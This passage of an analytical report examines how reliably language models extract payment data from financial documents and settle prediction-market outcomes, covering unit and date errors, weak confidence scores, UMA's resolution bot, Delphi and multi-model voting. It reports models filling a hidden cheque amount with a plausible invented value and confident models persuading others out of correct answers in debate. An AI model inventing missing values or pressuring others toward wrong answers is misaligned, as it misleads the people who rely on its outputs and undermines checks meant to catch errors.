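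Errors of unit or scale can affect nearly everything a model extracts. Nemotron, one of the models Moslonka and colleagues tested, scored only 15% on single figures because of a consistent scaling error. A stricter output format suppressed the error in the 31-figure task, where Nemotron found 65.5% of the figures. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, also lists confusion between millions and billions and between percentages and basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

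When a model gets a date wrong, it has often returned another date from the same page. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, gives the example of a broadcast order dated 21 July 2020, for which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned 6 August, the print date in the footer. A model could make the same mistake with a dividend notice, which may give an announcement date, an ex-date, a record date and a payment date.

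A model can also attach a correct value to the wrong security in a schedule of fund holdings. Zhang and colleagues list values attached to the wrong record among the typical failures in long lists. Jin and colleagues report a related error on a payment advice, where Gemini extracted the payer, GMMB Inc, as the billed customer instead of Katz Media Group. In a dividend notice, a model could confuse a company's ordinary shares with its preference shares.

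Gross and net amounts are easy to confuse because both are usually on the page. Lonkar illustrates this with an invented payment advice, on which a customer deducts 500 rupees from an invoice of 24,780 and pays 24,280. Jin and colleagues added rules to their prompt to resolve what they call the common confusion between net, gross and due amounts. If a dividend of €0.45 is subject to 25% withholding tax, the holder should receive about €0.34. If the model records €0.45 as the net amount, the holder also receives the money that should have been withheld as tax.

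Tests like these give the model a document and score what it extracts, so they are unlikely to reveal when a system treats a superseded notice as current. Suppose an issuer announces a payment of €0.45 and corrects it to €0.40 a week later. A model that reads the first notice perfectly would get full marks, but the payment would still be wrong because the system chose the wrong document.

A model can fill in a missing value with a plausible one. Choi and colleagues blacked out the amount in figures on each cheque but left the amount in words visible. GPT-4.1 then returned equal amounts for the two fields on 73.7% of the cheques, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49.0%. With the whole cheque visible, the rates were 5.3% and 5.8%. The most likely explanation is that the models inferred the hidden amount from the visible one, although, as Choi and colleagues point out, matching answers do not prove this.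 Comparing the two amounts is a standard way to detect errors and fraud, but a cheque passes that comparison if the model has made them equal.

A format check catches few of these errors. It would catch a blank compulsory field, an impossible date or an ISIN with the wrong check digit, but it would miss a scale error unless the amount exceeded a limit on plausible values. The wrong date, the wrong security, the gross amount, the superseded rate and the invented value can all be valid data. Jin and colleagues found that validation rules added little on their documents because the errors were well-formed, though they expected more benefit on documents with codes that have check digits. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name above, found that only 72.9% of fields were right even in outputs that met the required format.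 It tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families, which have newer successors. Arithmetic checks are stronger, since swapping net and gross breaks the rule that net plus tax equals gross, but they require a notice that states all three amounts.

### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

A model can give a confidence score with each value it extracts. If wrong values reliably had low scores, a system could settle the records with high scores and escalate the rest. Researchers measure how well the scores separate right values from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

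Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on three collections of invoices and advertising order forms. The models got 52% to 64% of fields right under scoring rules that required names and addresses to match exactly apart from accents, capitals and punctuation. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was between 0.55 and 0.74. Asking the same model five times and counting how often it repeated its answer was no better at identifying errors, because many errors were the same every time.

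Stated confidence was therefore almost useless for automatic approval. Even when up to 10% of approved fields were allowed to be wrong, the system could approve only 0.1% to 7% of fields. Jin and colleagues then trained a separate program to estimate whether each value was right, using the image quality, the value's position on the page, validation rules and a second model's answer. This raised the AUROC above 0.9 and let the system approve 49% to 72% of fields at the same tolerance, or 28% to 68% at a tolerance of 5%. But one error in every 20 approved fields is still far too many for payments. The method is also weakest on unfamiliar layouts, which notices from small issuers would often have.

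Other tests give mixed results. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.69 for stated confidence on invoices, and 0.71 for the probabilities that models assign to the words they produce. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, on a set of receipts where only 49% of its extracted values were right. The model worked from the receipts' text instead of their images, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model. An AUROC of 0.845 is good enough to decide which records a clerk should check first, but not to settle the others without review, because a wrong value still gets a higher score than a right one in about 15% of comparisons.

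A model's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong. For some cheques, GPT-4.1 returned two equal amounts, at least one of which was wrong according to the answer key. Its average confidence in the amount in figures was 94.9 out of 100 on those cheques, compared with 83.7 on all cheques. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was lower on its equivalent set, at 65.2 compared with 75.9 on all cheques. A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for another, and a firm would have to retest the threshold whenever it changed models.

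### Comparison with people

These error rates do not show whether a model makes more mistakes than a clerk. Financial Datasets, Hamotskyi and colleagues, Moslonka and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues give no error rates for people extracting the same data. When a test uses human answers as its key, it counts those answers as correct by definition. The Bundesbank data could provide a partial comparison because two people annotated nearly every test prospectus, but Hamotskyi and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed.

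The closest figure to an error rate for clerks comes from Moslonka and colleagues, who asked three people to judge whether software had correctly converted each of 273 tables from annual reports. All three agreed on 87.2% of the tables. Judging a table's layout is different from typing in a dividend, so this figure does not measure how often clerks make mistakes. A fair comparison would give clerks and a model the same notices under normal working conditions and check both against an answer key that neither helped write.

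## Language models proposing the outcomes of prediction markets

In a prediction market, someone has to read the news and declare what happened, and the market pays out based on that declaration. Tests of document reading don't include this payout step.

On Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, traders buy tokens for an outcome such as "yes" or "no". According to *Resolution*, Polymarket's guide to how markets are settled, each winning token pays $1 and each losing token pays nothing. A smart contract already holds the money, but it cannot determine the outcome itself, so it pays according to the outcome declared to it. If that outcome is wrong, the whole sum goes to the wrong people, whereas a misread dividend changes the size of a payment.

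### How the optimistic oracle declares an outcome

Polymarket gets its market outcomes from UMA, a blockchain project that runs an optimistic oracle. Each market's written rules specify the source of the answer, the end date and the treatment of unusual cases. After the event, a proposer submits an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects during the two-hour challenge period, the market pays out on the proposed outcome.

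Anyone who objects must deposit an equal bond. The first dispute starts a new round of proposing. If someone disputes the second proposal, holders of UMA's token vote after a debate of 24 to 48 hours. The vote takes about 48 hours, and the whole process lasts four to six days. Voters can choose "yes", "no", "too early" or an even split that pays $0.50 on each of the market's tokens.

The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond, and half of it goes to the winner. A disputer therefore stands to gain $375 or lose $750. If *p* is the probability that the disputer is right, disputing pays on average only when

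375*p* > 750(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

This discourages frivolous objections. It also gives outsiders a financial reason not to object when they think a proposal is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Traders with a lot of money in the market have more reason to object.

UMA had handled almost 60,000 proposals by June 2025 and reported that 98.2% of them went through without a dispute (UMA, 2025). More than 80% of the disputes were about timing, so UMA estimated that only 0.4% of proposals were challenged on their accuracy. These figures measure how often somebody objected, so a wrong proposal that nobody noticed within two hours would count as a success. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains how a baseball market between the Astros and the Dodgers paid out wrongly, and points out that the system works only if users notice new proposals in time.

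### The Optimistic Truth Bot

In March 2025, UMA started the Optimistic Truth Bot to test whether a language model could propose market outcomes. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt was only about 60% accurate, mainly because the models of the time could not reliably find current information. The first version of the new bot sent each question to Perplexity, an AI search service, in a single request. This version sometimes invented details, and it did badly on bitcoin prices and baseball scores even though these have exact public answers.

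The version that UMA (2025) described in July has three parts. A router classifies the question and sends it to one or more solvers. For asset prices and sports results, the solver writes a short program that requests the figure from the Binance exchange or a sports data service. For open-ended questions, the solver is Perplexity, and software deletes any sentence in its answer that has no link to a source. An overseer then checks the answer's format, its dates and its consistency with the market price. It can send an answer back with a reason, such as a missing citation or the wrong time zone, and the router tries again. After four failed attempts, the system marks the market "too early" and waits five minutes.

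The bot was most accurate with direct data feeds, where the model writes the query but does not have to find the answer in prose. After more than 3,000 markets, UMA reported 99.3% accuracy on sports and asset prices. "Mention" markets ask how often a speaker will say a certain word, so the bot has to find the right recording and a good transcript. Its accuracy on these was 72%, excluding markets that resolved as "too early". Overall accuracy was about 78%, or 95% excluding "too early" and evenly split outcomes.

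The difference between the last two figures shows how often the bot held back. Let *c* be the share of markets included in the 95% figure. The bot's correct answers in those markets cannot exceed its correct answers overall, so

0.95*c* ≤ 0.78, which gives *c* ≤ 0.82

The 95% figure therefore leaves out at least 18% of markets. By UMA's numbers, disputes about timing affect only about 1.5% of proposals, and markets rarely resolve to an even split. In most of the omitted markets, the bot presumably answered "too early" when people already had a correct answer. UMA, too, attributes the difference to the bot's caution.

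That kind of mistake only causes a delay. The wrong answers among the other 82% are more serious. If the bot had proposed them itself, up to 4% of all markets would have settled wrongly unless somebody objected within two hours. The 4% figure is about ten times UMA's estimate of how often human proposals face real challenges.

None of these answers triggered a payment, because the bot only published its recommendations on the social network X and people made the proposals. It also ran only after a person had proposed an outcome, which UMA used as a sign that evidence probably existed. The test therefore did not measure whether the bot could recognise when an event was over, which is part of a proposer's job.

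### Whether the price is independent evidence

The overseer rejects an answer if the market price implies a probability of at least 85% for the opposite outcome. UMA reasons that traders would notice a faulty data feed, because the odds would look wrong. This is sensible for a football score, since thousands of people may have watched the match, and their trades draw on information that the bot's feed lacks.

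However, traders profit from predicting what the market will pay, which can differ from what happened. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall notes that when traders distrust the way a market resolves, the price reflects both the event's probability and their guesses about the ruling. Traders can also see the human proposal by the time the bot runs, so the price may simply reflect that proposal.

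This check failed in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025, on which traders had bet about $7 million. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. The market then paid "yes". According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, somebody challenged the outcome, but a large holder of UMA's token cast many votes for "yes". Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

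On 25 March there was still about a week left for a deal, so the correct answer was "too early". If the bot had wrongly answered "yes", it would have passed the overseer's price check. The price predicted the payout well, but it was a poor indicator of whether a deal existed. If UMA scores the bot against final outcomes, the price check can raise the bot's measured accuracy in a case like this by letting a "yes" through and rejecting a "no".

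Strong disagreement between the model's answer and the market price is still useful to know about, but it would be safer to refer the case to a person than to ask the model again, since repeated attempts may push the model towards the traders' answer. UMA was also considering using the price to decide when the bot should start, which would mean the same price both triggered the answer and checked it.

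### Agreement with UMA on disputed markets

Disputed markets are the hardest test for a model. For *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once and had a final outcome. They had five models search the web and decide each market's outcome, using only information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model three times and used its majority answer.

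| Model | Matched UMA's final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

All five models now have successors. Consistency was a poor predictor of agreement with UMA, since GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its own answers more often than GPT-4o but matched fewer of UMA's outcomes.

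Wen and colleagues used UMA's outcomes as the answer key, so their study cannot show whether DeepSeek or UMA was right on the 27 markets where they differed. On the Ukraine minerals deal, for example, only "yes" would have been scored as right, because that was UMA's outcome. Two larger experiments, one on 1,189 questions and one by Chainlink on 1,660 markets, have the same limitation if their answer keys are recorded outcomes.

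The 89.58% warrants caution for other reasons too. The only safeguard against later information was an instruction in the prompt to ignore it, so a search could still have returned an article reporting the outcome. Wen and colleagues also do not report how many of the 259 markets ended in "no", so it is hard to know how well a program that always gave the most common answer would have done. Some of the outcomes probably did not come from a vote, because the typical history they describe has one dispute followed by an unchallenged second proposal, which settles the market without a vote under Polymarket's rules.

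Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. A platform could use such predictions to send risky markets to people from the start. On a set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time.

In practice, a much smaller share of the markets Claude flags would be disputed, because disputes are rare. Claude flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones. Wen and colleagues found disputes in 558 of 140,582 markets, or 0.4%. At that rate, Claude would flag about 200 of every 1,000 markets, and only one or two of those would be disputed.

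Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and that unclear wording is not decisive. The models' failure is weak evidence for this, since they may have missed what was unclear. But a word can also seem clear until something happens that it does not quite fit.

### The Zelenskyy suit and UMA's reply

One example is the word "suit" in a Polymarket question that asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. During that period, he attended a NATO summit in what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, much smarter than his usual military-style clothes. Trading on the question eventually exceeded $200 million.

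Hall notes that the BBC and other outlets called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. Some traders disagreed because he wore no tie and the pieces did not match. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that a menswear expert told *Wired* the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but most people would not think of it as one. Proposers submitted both answers, others disputed both, and the market finally paid "no".

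Many traders accused UMA's voters of manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, replied that there was no evidence of it. UMA argued that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the sake of the system's long-term health, Tim Craig reported for the news site DL News.

The argument has some merit because large token holders have an interest in UMA's reputation. But a token holder can also bet on Polymarket, and could win more from a large enough bet than they would lose from the damage to the token. The Defiant reported that the ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, and that there was no proof of collusion. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) later found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The two figures use different measures,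 so they do not show that concentration has increased.

The minerals vote is a stronger case against UMA than the dispute over the suit, because the minerals market paid out on "yes" although the agreement did not yet exist. Reasonable people could disagree about the suit, and a better model would not have settled the disagreement. In June 2025, less than three months after the minerals vote, UMA still wrote that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a prediction market goes to a vote.

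Disputes have become more common as Polymarket has grown. More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A lawsuit then alleged that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). Kalshi, a rival that is a regulated US exchange, decides disputes itself, which makes it clear who is responsible but requires traders to trust the company.

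### Who may propose

In August 2025, UMA let platforms restrict who could propose outcomes. Polymarket's initial list contained the 37 blockchain addresses that had made at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and had an accuracy above 95%. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains that newcomers often proposed wrong answers, sometimes at the urging of other users who then disputed the proposals for profit.

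The qualifying addresses had made 96% of proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The other 4% of proposals therefore contained about two-thirds of the errors. The comparison slightly favors the qualifying addresses because UMA measured their accuracy over the same three months it used to select them. Other users can still ask an approved proposer to submit an answer, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, and anyone can still dispute one. Polymarket's guide is outdated and still says that anyone can propose.

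The Optimistic Truth Bot would have struggled to qualify because its overall accuracy was far below the threshold, and even the 95% figure barely met it.

In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the software that connects UMA to Polymarket's newer contracts. The system still relies on proposals and disputes, but a trusted party must now trigger the final settlement, and Polymarket's administrators can decide a market that gets stuck. OpenZeppelin describes no role for a language model in declaring outcomes. An approved proposer could still submit a model's answer, and the blockchain would show only the proposer's address.

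### Markets that pay on a model's ruling

At least one platform pays out based on a language model's decision. Gensyn, which builds infrastructure for running AI models, launched Delphi for real-money trading in April 2026. Anyone can create a market there by choosing a model and writing the prompt it will use to decide the outcome. A model settles every market, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*.

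A person still submits the model's ruling to the contract. Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide from Delphi's test phase, describes how the market's creator runs the prompt after trading closes, pastes the model's response into a form, selects the outcome it indicates and confirms. Winners can then claim their money. If the creator does not settle the market within 24 hours, traders get refunds and the creator loses the money used to start the market.

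Market creators earn 1.5% of the trading volume, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi* notes that they also keep a position in the market. They may therefore profit more from one outcome than another, so they are not independent reviewers. Nobody can be sure that rerunning the prompt on a cloud model will give the same response. Gensyn also offers open models whose runs others can repeat exactly, but the creator has to enter the data by hand. Gensyn acknowledges that if a creator entered the wrong oil price, for example, a repeat run would still confirm the result.

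The guide describes no appeal process, such as a challenge period between the creator's confirmation and the payout or a vote afterwards. Traders can read the prompt before they bet and the model's response once the market has settled, but Gensyn cannot change a market's contract after launch. A wrong ruling can take money from the rightful winners, but the damage is limited because payouts come entirely from the money traders have put into that market, not from a larger common fund.

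The trading firm FalconX suggests in *Innovations in Prediction Markets* that AI judges could reduce or even eliminate contested settlements. Removing the means of contesting a settlement would have the same effect, so a drop in contested settlements would not show that the rulings were right.

Gensyn has not published an error rate for the AI judge. It admits that the judge can be wrong and that vague prompts led to wrong settlements during testing, and it has since given creators templates. Delphi displays each creator's settlement percentage, which Gensyn recommends as a sign of trustworthiness. But the percentage only measures the share of markets a creator has settled, so someone who settled every market wrongly could still score 100%.

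Hall makes the best case for this kind of system in an essay published by a16z crypto, a crypto investment firm that has backed Gensyn. Hall proposes fixing the exact model and prompt on the blockchain before trading starts. The model would have no money at stake, and it would not need to be perfect, because traders who knew how it tended to rule could allow for that in the price. Traders would need to see enough of its rulings first, so Hall recommends starting with small markets.

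Delphi's markets are meant to be small. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told The Block that the company wants niche markets that larger platforms would never build (*a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*). Small markets limit the cost of each mistake, but niche questions tend to have fewer published sources. Hall warns that planting a false story is easier in a minor outlet than in a major newspaper, and a model with only one obscure source would have nothing to compare it with.

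## Whether several models catch one another's errors

A market that settles on one model's answer has no protection when that model is wrong. It could instead ask several models and pay only when they agree. Chainlink's 2024 pilot applied the same check to company announcements, requiring the models to agree before it distributed a record. The check protects less the more often the models make the same mistakes.

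### One model on 1,660 markets

Chainlink has also tested a single model, GPT-4o, on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 in trading. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a program that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected full web pages and extracted an answer from them. The program's answers matched the recorded outcomes 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

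Sports results have an official source and a clear end. GPT-4o had more trouble with questions about time, such as how often Elon Musk tweeted about a subject in March or whether one announcement came before another. Putting explicit dates in the question helped.

Accuracy would probably be lower on obscure markets, which attract less press coverage than large ones. Chainlink suggested having several models check each outcome, but doubted whether this alone would remove biases that models share because they were trained on the same data.

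### Three models with the same evidence

In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether several models catch one another's errors, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the exchange Kalshi. All had closed since May 2025, and the answer to 59% of them was "no". The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. For each question, a search service found up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Every model received the same sources and returned an answer, its reasoning and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

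Kota combined the answers in several ways. In the confidence-weighted vote, a more confident model's answer got more weight. In the debate, each model answered alone, read the reasoning of the other two models, which were not named, and could then change its answer before a final majority vote.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
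| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Debate | 76.11% |

The best vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this improvement significant but reports no statistical test of it. The plain majority vote gained less. Kota's figures imply that the other two models outvoted DeepSeek on 44 questions and were right on 25 and wrong on 19, a split that could easily be chance. On election questions, the weighted vote got 91.3% right, compared with 95.0% for the best single model, because the majority sometimes overruled a model that was right.

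The effective sample is also smaller than 1,189, because the questions come from only 703 markets. With one question per market, independent voting was 81.9% accurate (95% confidence interval 78.9% to 84.6%), and a one-point gain is small compared with that range.

Kota also lists a score of 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from the same collection. The comparison is unfair because Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built the collection to test forecasts of events that had not yet happened, while Kota's models could read reports published after the event.

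### Why the vote gained so little

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.914

If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 91%, but it reached 83%. Kota measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69.

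For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and error correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of questions and Llama on 18.8%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.69. By the formula, both were wrong on about 13.5% of questions (0.033 + 0.102), which means Llama was wrong on about 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 3.3% of questions.

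In Kota's results, all three models gave the same wrong answer to 114 questions, or 9.6% of the total, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors. If their errors had been independent, all three would have given the same wrong answer to about seven questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* models with an average error correlation *r*, the number is

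*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kota's average correlation was about 0.60, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers and found that they had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above 2.6.

Part of Kota's correlation comes from giving every model the same ten sources. If each model had run its own search, one might have found an article the others missed.

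### How three models reach the same wrong answer

Kota sorts the errors into five types and illustrates four of them with a question, but does not report how common each type is.

Sometimes the search did not find the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the ten sources listed several other hosts and not him, so all three models answered "no".

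The models can also treat a lack of reports as proof that something did not happen. Another question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly pointed out that a forecast is not evidence that the index crossed that level, but then wrongly concluded that it had not.

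Three models all answered "no" when asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, although it did. One invented an interpretation of the question in which Star was a performer, and gave its answer with a confidence of 0.75. The other two reported that the word was not in their sources, although several of those sources covered the lyrics at length.

Kota's example of a shared misreading is a question about whether a US budget bill would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. According to the sources, the House version would cut about $625 billion, and the Senate version over $200 billion more. All three models identified that this would exceed the threshold, but answered "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. Kota calls this a bias, but the caution seems reasonable, and the case is much like the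 one about Powell, where evidence was also missing.

In all four examples, the models agreed on "no", but the correct answer was "yes". They could only answer "yes" or "no", so they could not indicate that the evidence was insufficient. Kota proposes adding that option, similar to the "too early" answer of UMA's bot.

### What debate changed

The fifth type of error is persuasion, in which a confident model talks another out of a correct answer. The figures do not support Kota's claim that persuasion caused the debate's low accuracy. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The debate got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote, a gap of about seven percentage points.

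Most of the drop came before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the voting experiment. Kota describes the first round as identical to the voting experiment but used separate prompts for the debate, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate does harm, though it also gives no reason to use debate.

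Better-controlled experiments also show little benefit from debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared debate with having each model reconsider its answer alone. On 4,900 questions, a majority vote after either method was right 77.35% of the time, but debate used 57% more text.

Debate can also hide disagreement, which is a more serious problem for automatic settlement. In Kota's experiment, the models initially disagreed on 187 questions and agreed on 58 of those after debating. About 33 of the agreed answers were right and 25 were wrong. A system that sends split votes to a person would have flagged all 25 of those questions before the debate and none after it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in groups of three copies of one model. Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote. It also raised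 the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with having each copy reconsider alone.

### Settling only the confident, unanimous answers

Voting is more useful for deciding which cases need human review. In the voting experiment, unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time, and answers from split votes only 57.8%. Kota then divided the questions at the median of the models' average confidence, 0.91. Unanimous answers were right 97.87% of the time above the median and 75.4% below it. Confidence made almost no difference to the accuracy of split votes.

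The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

| What settles automatically | Settled | Of these, wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority answer | 1,000 | 171 | 0 |
| Unanimous answers | 823 | 96 | 177 |
| Unanimous answers with high confidence | 474 | 10 | 526 |

The strictest rule removes 94% of the wrong settlements but covers only 47% of the questions, so people still have to decide the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. A firm might compensate the traders if ten markets worth $1,000 each were settled wrongly, but it could not do that for ten markets the size of Polymarket's $345 million dispute over Iran.

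The 97.87% accuracy is based on 12 errors in 563 questions, which is compatible with an error rate of about 1% to 4%. Kota also used the same questions to set the cut-off and measure accuracy. The cut-off was the median, a fairly neutral choice, so this probably did not inflate the result much, but a confidence of 0.91 could correspond to a different accuracy on other questions or with other models. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of the sports questions, which made up 23% of the sample, but on only 58.0% of the 50 questions about companies.

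Stated confidence worked better here than in the tests on invoices and order forms, where it was a poor guide to errors. A likely reason is that a model can more easily detect that its sources don't mention an outcome than that it copied the wrong one of two dates.

### Newer models and larger groups

DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more correlated among the more accurate ones, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

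*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A system that can only choose among its models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong, so no vote among these models could exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, and the problems are much harder than reading a dividend notice. A firm could still use the method to measure the same limit on its own documents before building a voting system.

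Votes usually fall well short of that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli's nine models did no better as a panel than the best of them alone. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their votes had been independent, unanimous answers would almost certainly have been right. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another, so some of the errors are debatable.

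Choosing models from different developers is a sensible precaution, but it may do little to reduce shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim, using small programs that read each model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another version of the programs they jointly accepted more than same-family pairs did. Lower correlation doesn't always reduce joint errors, because these also depend on each model's own error rate. Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one whose errors are less correlated with the others' can therefore cancel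 the benefit.

Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for asking several models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

### From yes-or-no questions to dividend notices

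Kota's 97.87% can't be applied to dividends as an error rate. A dividend notice usually states the amount, so the models rarely have to infer an answer from missing news reports. Two models that are both wrong about an amount can also give different answers, whereas two that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same one. If one model misplaces a decimal point by accident, the others are unlikely to do the same, so a rule requiring the models to agree would usually stop the record.

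This protection is much weaker when the notice contains a plausible wrong figure, such as the gross amount or last year's dividend, because all the models may pick the same one. It fails completely if the software gives all of them a superseded notice.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) describes the test most similar to a dividend pipeline. Four open-weight models looked through 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in the companies' loan terms, such as a rule that a leverage ratio may not exceed 4 to 1. Software selected the relevant passages, and every model read the same ones under the same instructions. In about 89% of the reports, all four models agreed on whether there was a limit.

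To check the agreed answers, Gun had two stronger models read a sample of the reports in full and settled their disagreements by hand. Of the 140 sampled reports in which all four models had found a limit, 138 contained one. Of those in which all four had found none, about 5% contained one (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). The 5% figure falls to about 1% with a narrower definition of a limit, and it depends on the judgement of the two stronger models, which could both make the same mistakes.

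Gun traced all 16 missed limits in the main sample to rules the four models shared. In eight cases, the instructions did not ask for that kind of clause. In five, the software had not selected the passage. Two limits were formulas, and the software counted only plain numbers. In the last case, every model found the limit, a minimum ratio of 2 to 1, but the sentence ran across a page break. The models left the page number out of their quotations, so the software could not find the quoted text in the report and discarded all four correct answers.

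A different model can help when the error lies in a model's judgement. In another 56 reports, the original four models had all found a loan limit but labelled it as something else, usually a regulatory requirement for banks, so the software dropped it. When Gun later added a newer model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, the system counted a limit in 41 of those reports. The newer model could not have found a limit in a passage that the software never selected.

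For dividends, Gun's results suggest more caution when every model leaves a field blank than when every model finds an amount. If the software gives the models only the first page of a notice and the withholding tax is on the third, every model will leave the tax field blank. A system that escalates only disagreements would then pay the gross amount.

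## Language-model agents that can send money

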